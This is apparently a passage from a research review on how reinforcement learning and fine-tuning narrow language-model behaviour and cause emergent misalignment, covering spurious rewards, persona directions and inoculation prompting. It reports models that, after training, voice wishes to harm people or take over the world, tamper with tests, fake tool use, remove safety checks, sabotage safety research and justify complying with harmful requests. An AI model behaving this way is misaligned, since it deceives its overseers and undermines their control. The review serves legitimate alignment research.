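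Models usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. In one mixture, a small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, and ended up using TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell.

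Model size also affected which format became dominant. Given the same three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, which was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to solve problems in words. The earlier example can't produce either exception because it keeps each format's accuracy fixed. In a real run, a format's accuracy changes as the model trains on it, so one that improves quickly can overtake one that started ahead.

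RL can also make a habit more common even when it doesn't improve the answers. One model had been trained only on TinyGSM, where the comments that open each program use either single or double quotation marks. During RL, the model settled on one kind, although the choice doesn't affect the answer.

These experiments show narrowing on new problems of the same kind as those in training. They can't show whether a format carries over into conversation, because the models had learned almost nothing except maths. The next set of experiments suggests that larger models may also converge less completely.

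### Strengthening a habit with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, regardless of whether it was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded a particular wrong answer to each problem, and by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

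Before training, 65% of this model's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the program and then predicted the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4%, so writing code helps this model.

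Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the direction of the change has to come from GRPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, further rewards for it have no effect, but penalties still apply and tend to push it back down. Once the probability has fallen past the lower limit, penalties have no effect, but rewards still push it back up. Very common tokens can't reach the upper limit, so they get only the upward correction and become more likely overall.

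When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, code use and accuracy no longer rose steadily. Other runs without clipping improved or worsened depending on the random seed. This is consistent with the finding that entropy collapses without clipping under ordinary rewards, because a correct reward already favours some answers over others.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, a closely related model, initially used code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were correct, against 61.5% of its answers without code. By contrast with the previous model, it used less code after training that rewarded correct answers, or even wrong ones. Nearly all of its gain came from problems where it switched from code to words. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from uninformative rewards, and some got worse.

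With correct rewards, the maths model's use of code rose and then fell to 47% of answers after 150 steps. A model of this size could therefore keep using two formats while its accuracy improved, unlike the small models in *Echo Chamber*.

### What the critics dispute

Critics have mostly challenged the accuracy gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to benchmark contamination. Some of Shao and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, the weak and uninformative rewards produced changes of −0.4 to +4.5 points.

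*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the retrieval of memorised answers to specific layers of the network. However, it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by switching to code would also meet that test.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that it describes as uncontaminated, and argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change entropy. It adds that lower entropy can leave a model settled on a poor solution, so random rewards cannot replace real ones.

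Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several RL papers, including this one, underestimated their starting models' scores. A better prompt might recover part of the gain without training. Shao and colleagues support this objection with their finding that even meaningless placeholder text could raise the starting score considerably. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they also say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

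These objections do less to weaken the finding that matters for off-domain drift, that training raised the share of answers containing code. That share doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so neither a low baseline score nor leaked test answers would rule out the rise. Memorised solutions might themselves contain code, but training would still have strengthened a habit that the reward didn't require.

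Shao and colleagues counted code only in answers to maths problems, so they didn't measure whether the habit of using code spreads beyond maths. In a few examples, the untrained Qwen model stopped using code when they retold a benchmark problem as a different story. If the habit depends that much on how a question is presented, strengthening it on competition problems may have little effect on how the model writes a letter of complaint.

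### Does holding entropy up protect other behaviour?

If lost entropy causes changes elsewhere, preventing the loss should prevent those changes. The closest test in *Echo Chamber* used a stronger KL penalty, and the model kept producing some ordinary-language solutions alongside those in the TinyGSM format. Single-try accuracy was about the same, and the share of problems solved within 64 tries no longer fell. But the test problems were still school maths, and a KL penalty limits other changes to the model besides the loss of entropy.

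*EchoRL* (2026) gives scores on untrained subjects for two methods that differ in how they treat entropy. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that includes the raised clipping limit along with several other changes. Over three runs each, the results were:

| Untrained test | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-c (school science) | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.3 | 39.6 |
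| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 45.0 | 52.6 |

Almost all of DAPO's advantage comes from one test, and any of the changes DAPO makes could be responsible. DAPO was also better at the maths it trained on, so its higher scores elsewhere might come from better reasoning rather than higher entropy. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure tone or variety.

Other entropy-control methods have been tested on tasks closer to the training task. Hao and colleagues scored their method on six maths and three coding benchmarks, and the methods of Cui and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues have also been tested on maths. These results don't show whether a model with steadier entropy would follow instructions better or write more varied letters.

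A direct test would start from one model and run maths RLVR with and without entropy control, stopping both runs at the same maths accuracy. Researchers would then compare instruction following, tone and the variety of stories, with several seeds per method. If entropy stayed high and instruction following still fell, entropy collapse could not have caused that loss. If instruction following held up under entropy control, the result would be harder to interpret, because most methods of controlling entropy also change which tokens get updated, and by how much.

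### Concentration without a direction

Even a successful test of that kind would solve only part of the problem, because entropy doesn't show which behaviour becomes dominant. In *Echo Chamber*, models of two sizes each settled on a single format, but the format differed between the sizes. An entropy curve would show the narrowing in each, but not whether the model now writes programs or prose.

The earlier swap from 60/40 to 40/60, which left entropy unchanged, has a counterpart in fiction. Li and colleagues classified the emotion in each sentence of the *New Yorker* continuations:

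| Emotion | Pretrained model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 13% | 45% |
| Everything else | 7% | 34.5% |

The entropy of these four categories barely changed, from 1.17 for the pretrained model to 1.19 for the final one, but the fiction went from mostly conflict and surprise to mostly calm narration. A model can therefore keep the same spread over emotions while the most common emotions change. All of post-training contributed to this shift, so it isn't evidence about RLVR in particular.

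## Does narrow training move trait directions that were already in the model?

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, so a model learns to write as a careful doctor, a sarcastic columnist or the villain of a story. One explanation of which behaviour becomes dominant is that narrow training strengthens a character that suits the trained task, and that character could then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

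### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

The best-known example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and in some it wrote that it wanted to hurt people or take over the world.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the insecure code as educational material. The educational version used nearly the same code, so exposure to insecure code can't be the whole cause.

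The size of the effect depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked out afterwards as interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they trained twice each, only two became misaligned in both runs and three more in one run. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. So even deliberately bad training data don't always change a model's wider behaviour, and stopping earlier often avoids the change.

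### Measuring a trait inside the network

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations, which form a vector h. A trait direction v is a vector of length 1 in the same space, and the trait's strength is the dot product h·v. Researchers can intervene on it in two ways:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, which gives h + αv.
- Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along the direction, which gives h − (h·v)v.

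If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 2. Steering with α = 1 gives (2.6, 1.8), with a strength of 3, and removal gives (0.8, −0.6), with a strength of 0. A direction can be stronger in reckless models without making them reckless, but if steering produces the trait and removal reduces it, the direction probably has some influence on behaviour.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) finds a trait direction by having a model answer questions under different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Some prompts call for the trait and others discourage it. The trait direction is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers. Researchers can then compare the direction's strength in the model before and after fine-tuning.

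### Rewarding bad answers

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether RL can also cause emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and a "helpful-only" version post-trained without safety data. The prompts asked for code or for advice on health, law or car maintenance. A language model graded each answer, rewarding insecure code or inaccurate advice in some runs and good answers in others.

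The researchers then asked 44 unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% before training. Rewarding good answers never made them misaligned, but rewarding bad answers did in many of the domains. One exception was ordinary o3-mini trained on health advice, which never learned to earn the reward and stayed at 0%.

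This result addresses a weakness in the SFT evidence. Bad answers for SFT usually come from another model told to give them, so they might carry traces of a harmful character for the trained model to copy. In RL, the only outside information is a score. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. But the grader was also a language model, and it may have given higher scores to answers that were malicious as well as wrong.

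The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than ordinary o3-mini. In matching supervised fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o, safety training made no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training, which can only reward answers the model already gives. If a model adopts a malicious character in one answer per thousand, a group of eight answers has a 0.8% chance of including at least one such answer, compared with 34% if it does so in one answer in twenty.

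The models' written reasoning also changed. Before training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After RL on bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". This was much less common after RL on good answers. The difference fits a change in character, but written reasoning doesn't show what changed in the model's activations.

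### The "toxic persona" component

To study a model's internals, Wang and colleagues switched to GPT-4o and supervised fine-tuning. They trained the model on insecure code and on bad advice in eight domains, including health, finance and maths. Every data set caused misalignment, but matching data sets of good answers did not.

They analysed these models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million components, of which 64 were active for any one token. Each component has its own direction in the activations. The researchers built the dictionary from the pretrained GPT-4o model, before any of this fine-tuning, and then searched it in four steps:

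1. They measured each component's average activity on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked all 2.1 million by how much they had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. They tried 15 steering strengths for each of the 40, and used the strongest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This gave a final list of ten.
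4. They subtracted each of the ten from the misaligned models to see whether the models improved, and read the texts that activated it most.

The most effective component ranked tenth in the first step. In pretraining text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that asked the model to play a character without rules. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine components were related to sarcasm or satire.

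The rise in this component separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The researchers had chosen the component partly because it rose in those same misaligned models, which makes the separation less impressive. The steering results are better evidence that the direction already had an effect in GPT-4o, because they involved no fine-tuning.

A further test may explain why SFT would strengthen the component. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the toxic persona, its loss fell on all the bad-advice data sets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Activating the persona makes bad advice easier to predict, so gradient descent on that advice would tend to strengthen it. The researchers did not test whether steering also raises the reward in RL, and they did not apply the sparse autoencoder to o3-mini. The study therefore shows that RL can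 cause emergent misalignment and that the toxic persona contributes to it after SFT, but not that RL works through the same component.

A model can also pass a behavioural test while its toxic persona component is above its original level. With 5% insecure code in the training data, the component rose, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. Misalignment appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure. Wang and colleagues also retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, but the component had not fallen all the way back to its original level.

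### Directions fixed before fine-tuning

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar direction without a sparse autoencoder. Soligo and colleagues calculated it by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from various other misaligned models made them more aligned. Different narrow data sets therefore seem to change a model in a similar way. But because the direction came from a fine-tuned model, fine-tuning might have created it.

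Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by extracting the directions first. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated answers under a neutral system prompt. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains and kept the four main directions for each domain. These four directions define a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

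The persona subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00078 for random ones. But random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat, and subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped across domains even more, at 0.801. Comparing the part of the persona subspaces that the domains share with the corresponding part for style is more informative. These two parts overlapped by 0.182, so about 82% of the shared persona part lies outside the style part. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by only 0.0016, so the model doesn't represent recklessness and style entirely separately.

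Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations of models during or after SFT on bad advice, and also added it to the original model:

| Intervention | Result with the persona subspace | Result with a random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed only after fine-tuning, while the model answered | Misalignment fell by 36% of its level | Rose by 1.6% |
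| Added to the original model, with no fine-tuning | Misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4% at the highest usable strength | No misalignment |

The fall to zero is weaker evidence that fine-tuning needs this subspace than it looks, because removing the subspace also wiped out the behaviour the model was supposed to learn. The model's score for giving bad advice in the trained domain dropped from 0.902 to 0.000. If a model never learns to give bad advice on one subject, there is nothing to spread to others. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to play a bad character.

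General damage is a less likely explanation, because the model's answers became more coherent. Removing the direction associated with the model's assistant role wasn't the cause either, because misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf adjusted the subspace to exclude that direction. But the random control matched only the number of dimensions removed. A random subspace carries very little of the model's normal activity, so removing it is a milder intervention than removing one that carries much of it.

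Adding the subspace at increasing strengths raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. This shows that the original model could already produce such behaviour. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning acts through the same subspace, since a direction built from descriptions of a reckless speaker might be expected to make answers reckless anyway.

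The 36% reduction from removing the subspace after fine-tuning is more direct evidence of what training did. It suggests that the subspace accounted for about a third of the misalignment in the fine-tuned model, although removing it at that stage may be a weaker intervention. The rest could come from other directions. Nadaf also cites a result from *Persona Vectors* in which penalizing a trait direction during training failed because the model came to represent the trait along different directions.

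Nadaf also tried blocking weight updates along the persona subspace, which barely changed the share of misaligned answers (26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it). Training can therefore strengthen a direction in the activations without changing the weights along that direction. For the same reason, a map of which weights changed, like those in the studies of update sparsity, may show little about a change in character.

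All these results come from supervised fine-tuning on one model. Nadaf extracted the subspace after instruction tuning, so it existed before the training on bad advice but may not date from pretraining.

### The first gradient step

Nadaf also measured the gradient overlap between insecure code and unrelated questions. For each question, let M be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. If L is the SFT loss on code, the first step changes M by approximately

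ΔM ≈ η · ∇M · u, with u = −sign(∇L).

This is the earlier overlap formula adapted to the Adam optimiser. Adam's first step moves every weight by η and uses only the sign of that weight's gradient.

Over 75 groups of questions, the first step on insecure code raised M more than the first step on the educational version did. The difference was positive in 69% of the groups. But it was only about 7% of the effect that both data sets had in common, and ordinary training data had that effect as well:

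| Data for the first step | Overlap with M (cosine) |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.023 |
| Insecure code no longer matched to its requests | 0.032 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

A training step on harmless chat pushed the model towards the misaligned answers slightly more directly than a step on insecure code did. Most of this overlap is therefore unrelated to bad intent, and Nadaf doesn't identify its cause. The measurement confirms that an update on code can affect answers to unrelated questions from the first step, but it is weak evidence of a specific change in character.

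The first step also predicted which questions would shift most over 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Nadaf attributes most of this correlation to some questions being easier to shift than others, regardless of the training data.

The difference between insecure and educational code did not carry over to the models' answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The control result that defined emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore did not reproduce in these runs. One reason may be that misaligned answers are rare, so a small change in their log-odds barely changes how often they appear.

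### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

The RL runs on o3-mini deliberately rewarded bad answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* studies a setup closer to ordinary RLVR, in which instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters learn to answer harmless factual questions using a search engine. The reward depends only on matching the correct answer and using the right format.

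Harmful searches appear when a short prompt makes these models search before they can refuse. To study this, the researchers extracted directions from the instruction-tuned models at the point where a search begins. For Qwen, they took harmful requests and subtracted the average activations before safe searches from those before harmful ones. For Llama, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. They then followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model through 200 steps of GRPO. Accuracy on ordinary questions improved, searches under the short prompt became more harmful, and the activations moved to about 2.5 times their original distance along the harmful direction.

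This is direct evidence that RL with a correct reward can move a model along a direction it already had. It is less clear what the direction represents. Adding twice the direction to the starting models raised the search safety score from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama, even though the published definition has it pointing from safe towards harmful, which should make searches more harmful. The published signs may be inconsistent. Alternatively, the direction may represent how harmful a request seems. Strengthening it would then make the model more cautious, and the movement during RL wouldn't explain the harmful searches. The steering test also used earlier layers than the ones the researchers tracked during training.

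Another experiment lowered the reward when activations pointed in the harmful direction. This penalty restored search safety to its starting level with little loss of accuracy. But the activations came from running a frozen copy of the starting model on the text the trained model had written up to the search. The penalty therefore acted on the trained model's wording and did not directly constrain its activations.

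The random control for this penalty is also uninformative. The penalty applied only to positive values, and the random direction never produced one on the training queries, so that run was in effect trained without a penalty.

The reward can explain the result without a harmful character. It favours searches that stay close to the question, because they tend to find the answer. A model that learns to copy the question into the search box will also copy a harmful one if a prompt makes it search before refusing. The researchers propose a similar explanation, that searching accurately conflicts with the habit of rephrasing harmful requests. They ran each configuration only once, but search safety fell in both model families and with both PPO and GRPO.

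### Ordinary maths and code training

None of these studies measures a trait direction before and after RLVR on maths or code with a correct reward. The closest experiments each lack one part of that test.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written maths and code and found little activity in the toxic persona component. This was supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, and a different trait could have moved. They also compared two RL runs of a model in the o3-mini family on programming tasks. The model trained with a weak grader learned to cheat by tampering with the tests in about 80% of its attempts, while the one trained with a strict grader almost never cheated. Both models scored 0% on the 44 questions.

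Subtler tests did distinguish them. The researchers measured how often each model pretended to have used a tool it lacked, and how often it removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal. During training, both behaviours became more common in the model that cheated and less common in the other. In this comparison, correctly rewarded code RL made the model more honest, at least by these two measures. The evidence is only behavioural, because the analysis of activations used a GPT-4o model trained by SFT to cheat. (The next section deals with reward hacking in production training.)

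*Self-Jailbreaking* measured a direction for compliance before and after harmless reasoning training. It used the *Persona Vectors* procedure to find the direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then compared that model with s1.1-7B, which other researchers had trained from it by SFT on 1,000 reasoning problems. On harmful requests, the starting model's activations pointed strongly away from compliance. Those of s1.1-7B pointed strongly towards it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

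The model's reasoning then added to the shift. In some answers, s1.1-7B wrote sentences that justified helping, for example by supposing that the user was only curious. These sentences raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1. When the researchers made the model rewrite such a sentence until it no longer made excuses, the score barely changed. Reasoning models in the study still correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked, so harmless training can make a model more compliant without removing its ability to recognise harm.

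Because s1.1-7B was trained by SFT, the result doesn't show that RL would have the same effect. The study also found high rates of harmful answers in models it classes as trained only by RL, including the maths model of Huan and colleagues. But that model was built from a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, so its harmful answers don't necessarily mean that RL removed any safety training. Cho and colleagues compared models more directly, before and after RLVR, and found that it mostly did not increase harmful answers.

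*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) links RLVR to accuracy that depends less on the character a prompt asks the model to play. It also reports that an RLVR-trained model was less convincing as a kindergartener than a model without RLVR. The proposed cause is that training favours some styles over others, in the same way that it made one solution format more common in *Echo Chamber*.

Suppose a model solves maths problems in two styles, each half the time, and gets 80% right in one and 40% in the other. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the optimal policy uses the more accurate style 58% of the time, and this share approaches 67% as the penalty weakens. Like Cho and colleagues' safety proof, the argument treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't show that the style would spread to ordinary conversation. The study doesn't measure a trait direction.

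*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies vectors that researchers train with an objective similar to GRPO and add to a model's activations. It shows that tools for studying directions can be applied to RL, but uses them to explain reasoning rather than character.

| Training | Method | Rewarded or taught good answers? | Trait direction measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice and insecure code, o3-mini | RL | No | No |
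| Bad advice and insecure code, GPT-4o | SFT | No | Yes, the toxic persona rose |
| Answering questions by search, Qwen and Llama | RL | Yes | Yes, but its meaning is uncertain |
| Programming with a strict grader, o3-mini family | RL | Yes | No |
| Human-written maths and code, GPT-4o | SFT | Mostly | Yes, the toxic persona was not very active |
| Reasoning problems, s1.1-7B | SFT | Yes | Yes, compliance rose |

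The missing measurement could be made with an existing method. *Self-Jailbreaking* uses a compliance direction and several RL-trained models, but it measures movement along that direction mainly in s1.1-7B. Applying the same procedure to an instruction-tuned model before and after maths RLVR would show whether its compliance had shifted. Steering would then be needed to test whether the shift affected its answers.

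## Why can similar training produce different changes in character?

Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's wider behaviour much less when the requests presented the code as teaching material.

### Two explanations of the spread

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects. In the inference explanation, a model learns during pretraining to predict text by many authors, whose traits carry over from one subject to another. For example, someone who hides flaws in code probably gives bad medical advice too. Bad code is therefore evidence about its author, and training on it strengthens a general trait that affects the model's answers on every subject. In the by-product explanation, which doesn't require a general trait, weight changes that serve the narrow task also affect other behaviour through gradient overlap, and some of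 those side effects happen to be harmful.

A calculation shows what the inference explanation predicts. Suppose that 1% of authors give bad answers in any one subject, independently of the others, and a further 0.1% give bad answers in every subject. Enough bad code rules out a good programmer. The author is then ten times as likely to be bad only at code as to be bad at everything, so the chance of a generally bad author is 9%. If the same author also gives bad medical advice, that chance rises to 91%, because only 0.01% of authors would be bad at both subjects by coincidence, compared with the 0.1% who are bad at everything. But if a security course asked for the bad code, good and bad authors would be equally likely to write it, so the chance would stay at 0.1%. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but if the inference explanation is right, it should change behaviour in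 the same direction.

| Comparison | Inference predicts | By-product predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers, with an innocent reason in the request | Much less spread | Similar spread, unless the new wording changes the gradients |
| Same amount of bad data, over more subjects | More spread | About the sum of the separate effects, or less if the updates interfere |
| First update | A stronger push towards harmful answers when the data suggest bad intent | A push from many kinds of data, whatever their intent |

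The effect of educational framing in GPT-4o favours the inference explanation. The first update gives some support to both explanations, because in Nadaf's measurements any real text produced most of the push and only a small part depended on apparent intent.

Nadaf tested the second prediction by spreading about 230,000 tokens of bad data over code, medicine, finance and extreme sports. Training on all four subjects together raised the average log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 128.2 nats. Adding the weight changes from four single-subject runs raised it by 115.6. The extra 12.6 nats fit the inference explanation, but harmless data on four subjects produced a rise of 115.2, so about 90% of the effect did not depend on the data being bad. The 12.6-nat difference also reversed when Nadaf subtracted the change in the log-probability of aligned answers.

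The difference between good and bad data was clearer in the models' actual answers. After training on four subjects, models gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time if the data were bad and 1.0% if they were harmless. The average for bad data on a single subject was 15.4%, but the difference between that and 26.9% could be due to chance, so the evidence that more varied data increase the harm is still weak. Nadaf concludes that the inference explanation accounts for the harmful part of the change, which comes on top of a broad drift that has little to do with intent.

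### Reward hacking in RL

In these SFT experiments, the models learned from bad answers they had not written. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) instead studied models that learned to cheat during RL at Anthropic. The models first learned about shortcuts, either from synthetic documents added to their training data or from their prompts. They then trained on production coding tasks where those shortcuts could earn the reward without a real solution.

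*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced this other misbehaviour. The inference explanation predicts this, since cheating with permission is weaker evidence of bad character. On the by-product explanation, permission should matter less if the model writes much the same code with or without it.

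A replication with open models found less consistent effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on programming problems with similar loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the shortcuts and told the model not to use them. In the other, the models had learned about the shortcuts from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models failed to. The table shows how often the Olmo models then behaved badly:

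| Model and run | Average over six tests | "Frame Colleague" test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Much of each average comes from a single test. In the first Olmo 7B run, the other five tests averaged only 2.4%. As a control, the researchers also ran the same RL with the shortcuts disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned after learning to cheat than after the control run. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its control model had also become slightly more misaligned.

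The synthetic documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any RL, which did not happen in the Anthropic study. When the prompt described the shortcuts, Olmo 7B's average was 4.0% without a KL penalty and 4.3% with one, so the penalty gave no visible protection in that setting.

The two studies also seem to disagree about the effect of giving the model permission to cheat. In the replication, asking the model to cheat led to the highest average misalignment. A reader raised this conflict in the discussion under Golechha and colleagues' post, and the person who replied agreed that low rates and wide error bars make the result hard to interpret. The Anthropic result therefore supports the inference explanation in RL, but the open-model experiments have not yet confirmed it.

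### Making bad behaviour expected

SFT allows a cleaner test of framing, because researchers can keep the answers fixed and change only the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) did this with several data sets, including one from *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) that contains examples of models exploiting the way their work is scored. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these examples made it broadly misaligned, while similar examples without the cheating did not. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned by imitating examples of cheating, without discovering a shortcut itself during RL.

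Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it for testing. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but misalignment on unrelated questions almost disappeared. The researchers call this inoculation prompting and suggest that the educational requests in the insecure-code experiment worked the same way.

The same sentence also helped with a data set that contained nothing harmful, only answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a love of solos on an out-of-tune recorder. SFT on these answers caused some broad misalignment, while SFT on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd preferences as signs of bad intent. A simpler possibility is that the answers are unlike an ordinary assistant's, so learning them weakens the assistant's usual character in general.

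The effect of an inoculation prompt depends on its wording. For insecure code, a prompt that described subtly flawed code reduced misalignment, but a similar prompt that only mentioned writing code did not. Using different prompts in training and testing is therefore not enough to reduce misalignment.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with "You are Bob" as the prompt. When tested without that prompt, the model wrote in capitals but used much less Spanish. The name could only have had this effect because the model had learned that Bob speaks Spanish. A matching experiment with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, showed a weaker effect.

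Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works by making a trait less surprising to the model, which leaves less for training to change. If the model currently shows a trait with probability p, an SFT step on an answer with that trait raises the trait's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. At a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 95%, the factor is only 0.05, so the update has less effect on the weights that other prompts share.

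In RL, the model must produce a habit before a reward can strengthen it, so the calculation differs from the one for SFT. If the habit has probability p and raises the reward by one point, the average push on its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is about 0.010 when p is 1% and 0.048 when p is 95%. An inoculation prompt that raises p can therefore make the first RL steps larger, but it also leaves less to learn over the whole run. To reach 99%, the log-odds must rise by 9.2 from 1%, but by only 1.7 from 95%. The SFT argument therefore doesn't settle whether inoculation should work in RL. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Azarbal and colleagues in which similar prompts reduced cheating in RL.

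Other SFT results only partly support the surprise explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, measured how strongly different prompts brought out bad behaviour before training. In four experiments, the prompts that brought out more bad behaviour also tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the prompts made a Qwen model without instruction tuning cheat before training, but using them during training still reduced cheating afterwards. The prompts may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to observe, or something else may also contribute.

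Inoculation also has side effects. One of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to follow harmful requests in general. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about writing code could still bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated during training on insecure code. (They give the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.) An inoculated model may therefore have learned the bad behaviour but tied it to certain prompts.

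### Bad character or sensitivity to prompts?

Wyse and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Emergent Misalignment as Prompt Sensitivity*, that fine-tuning makes the model follow cues in the prompt more readily and read hostile intent into harmless questions. The model would then give harmful answers in response to what it infers the user wants, which doesn't require a lasting preference for harm.

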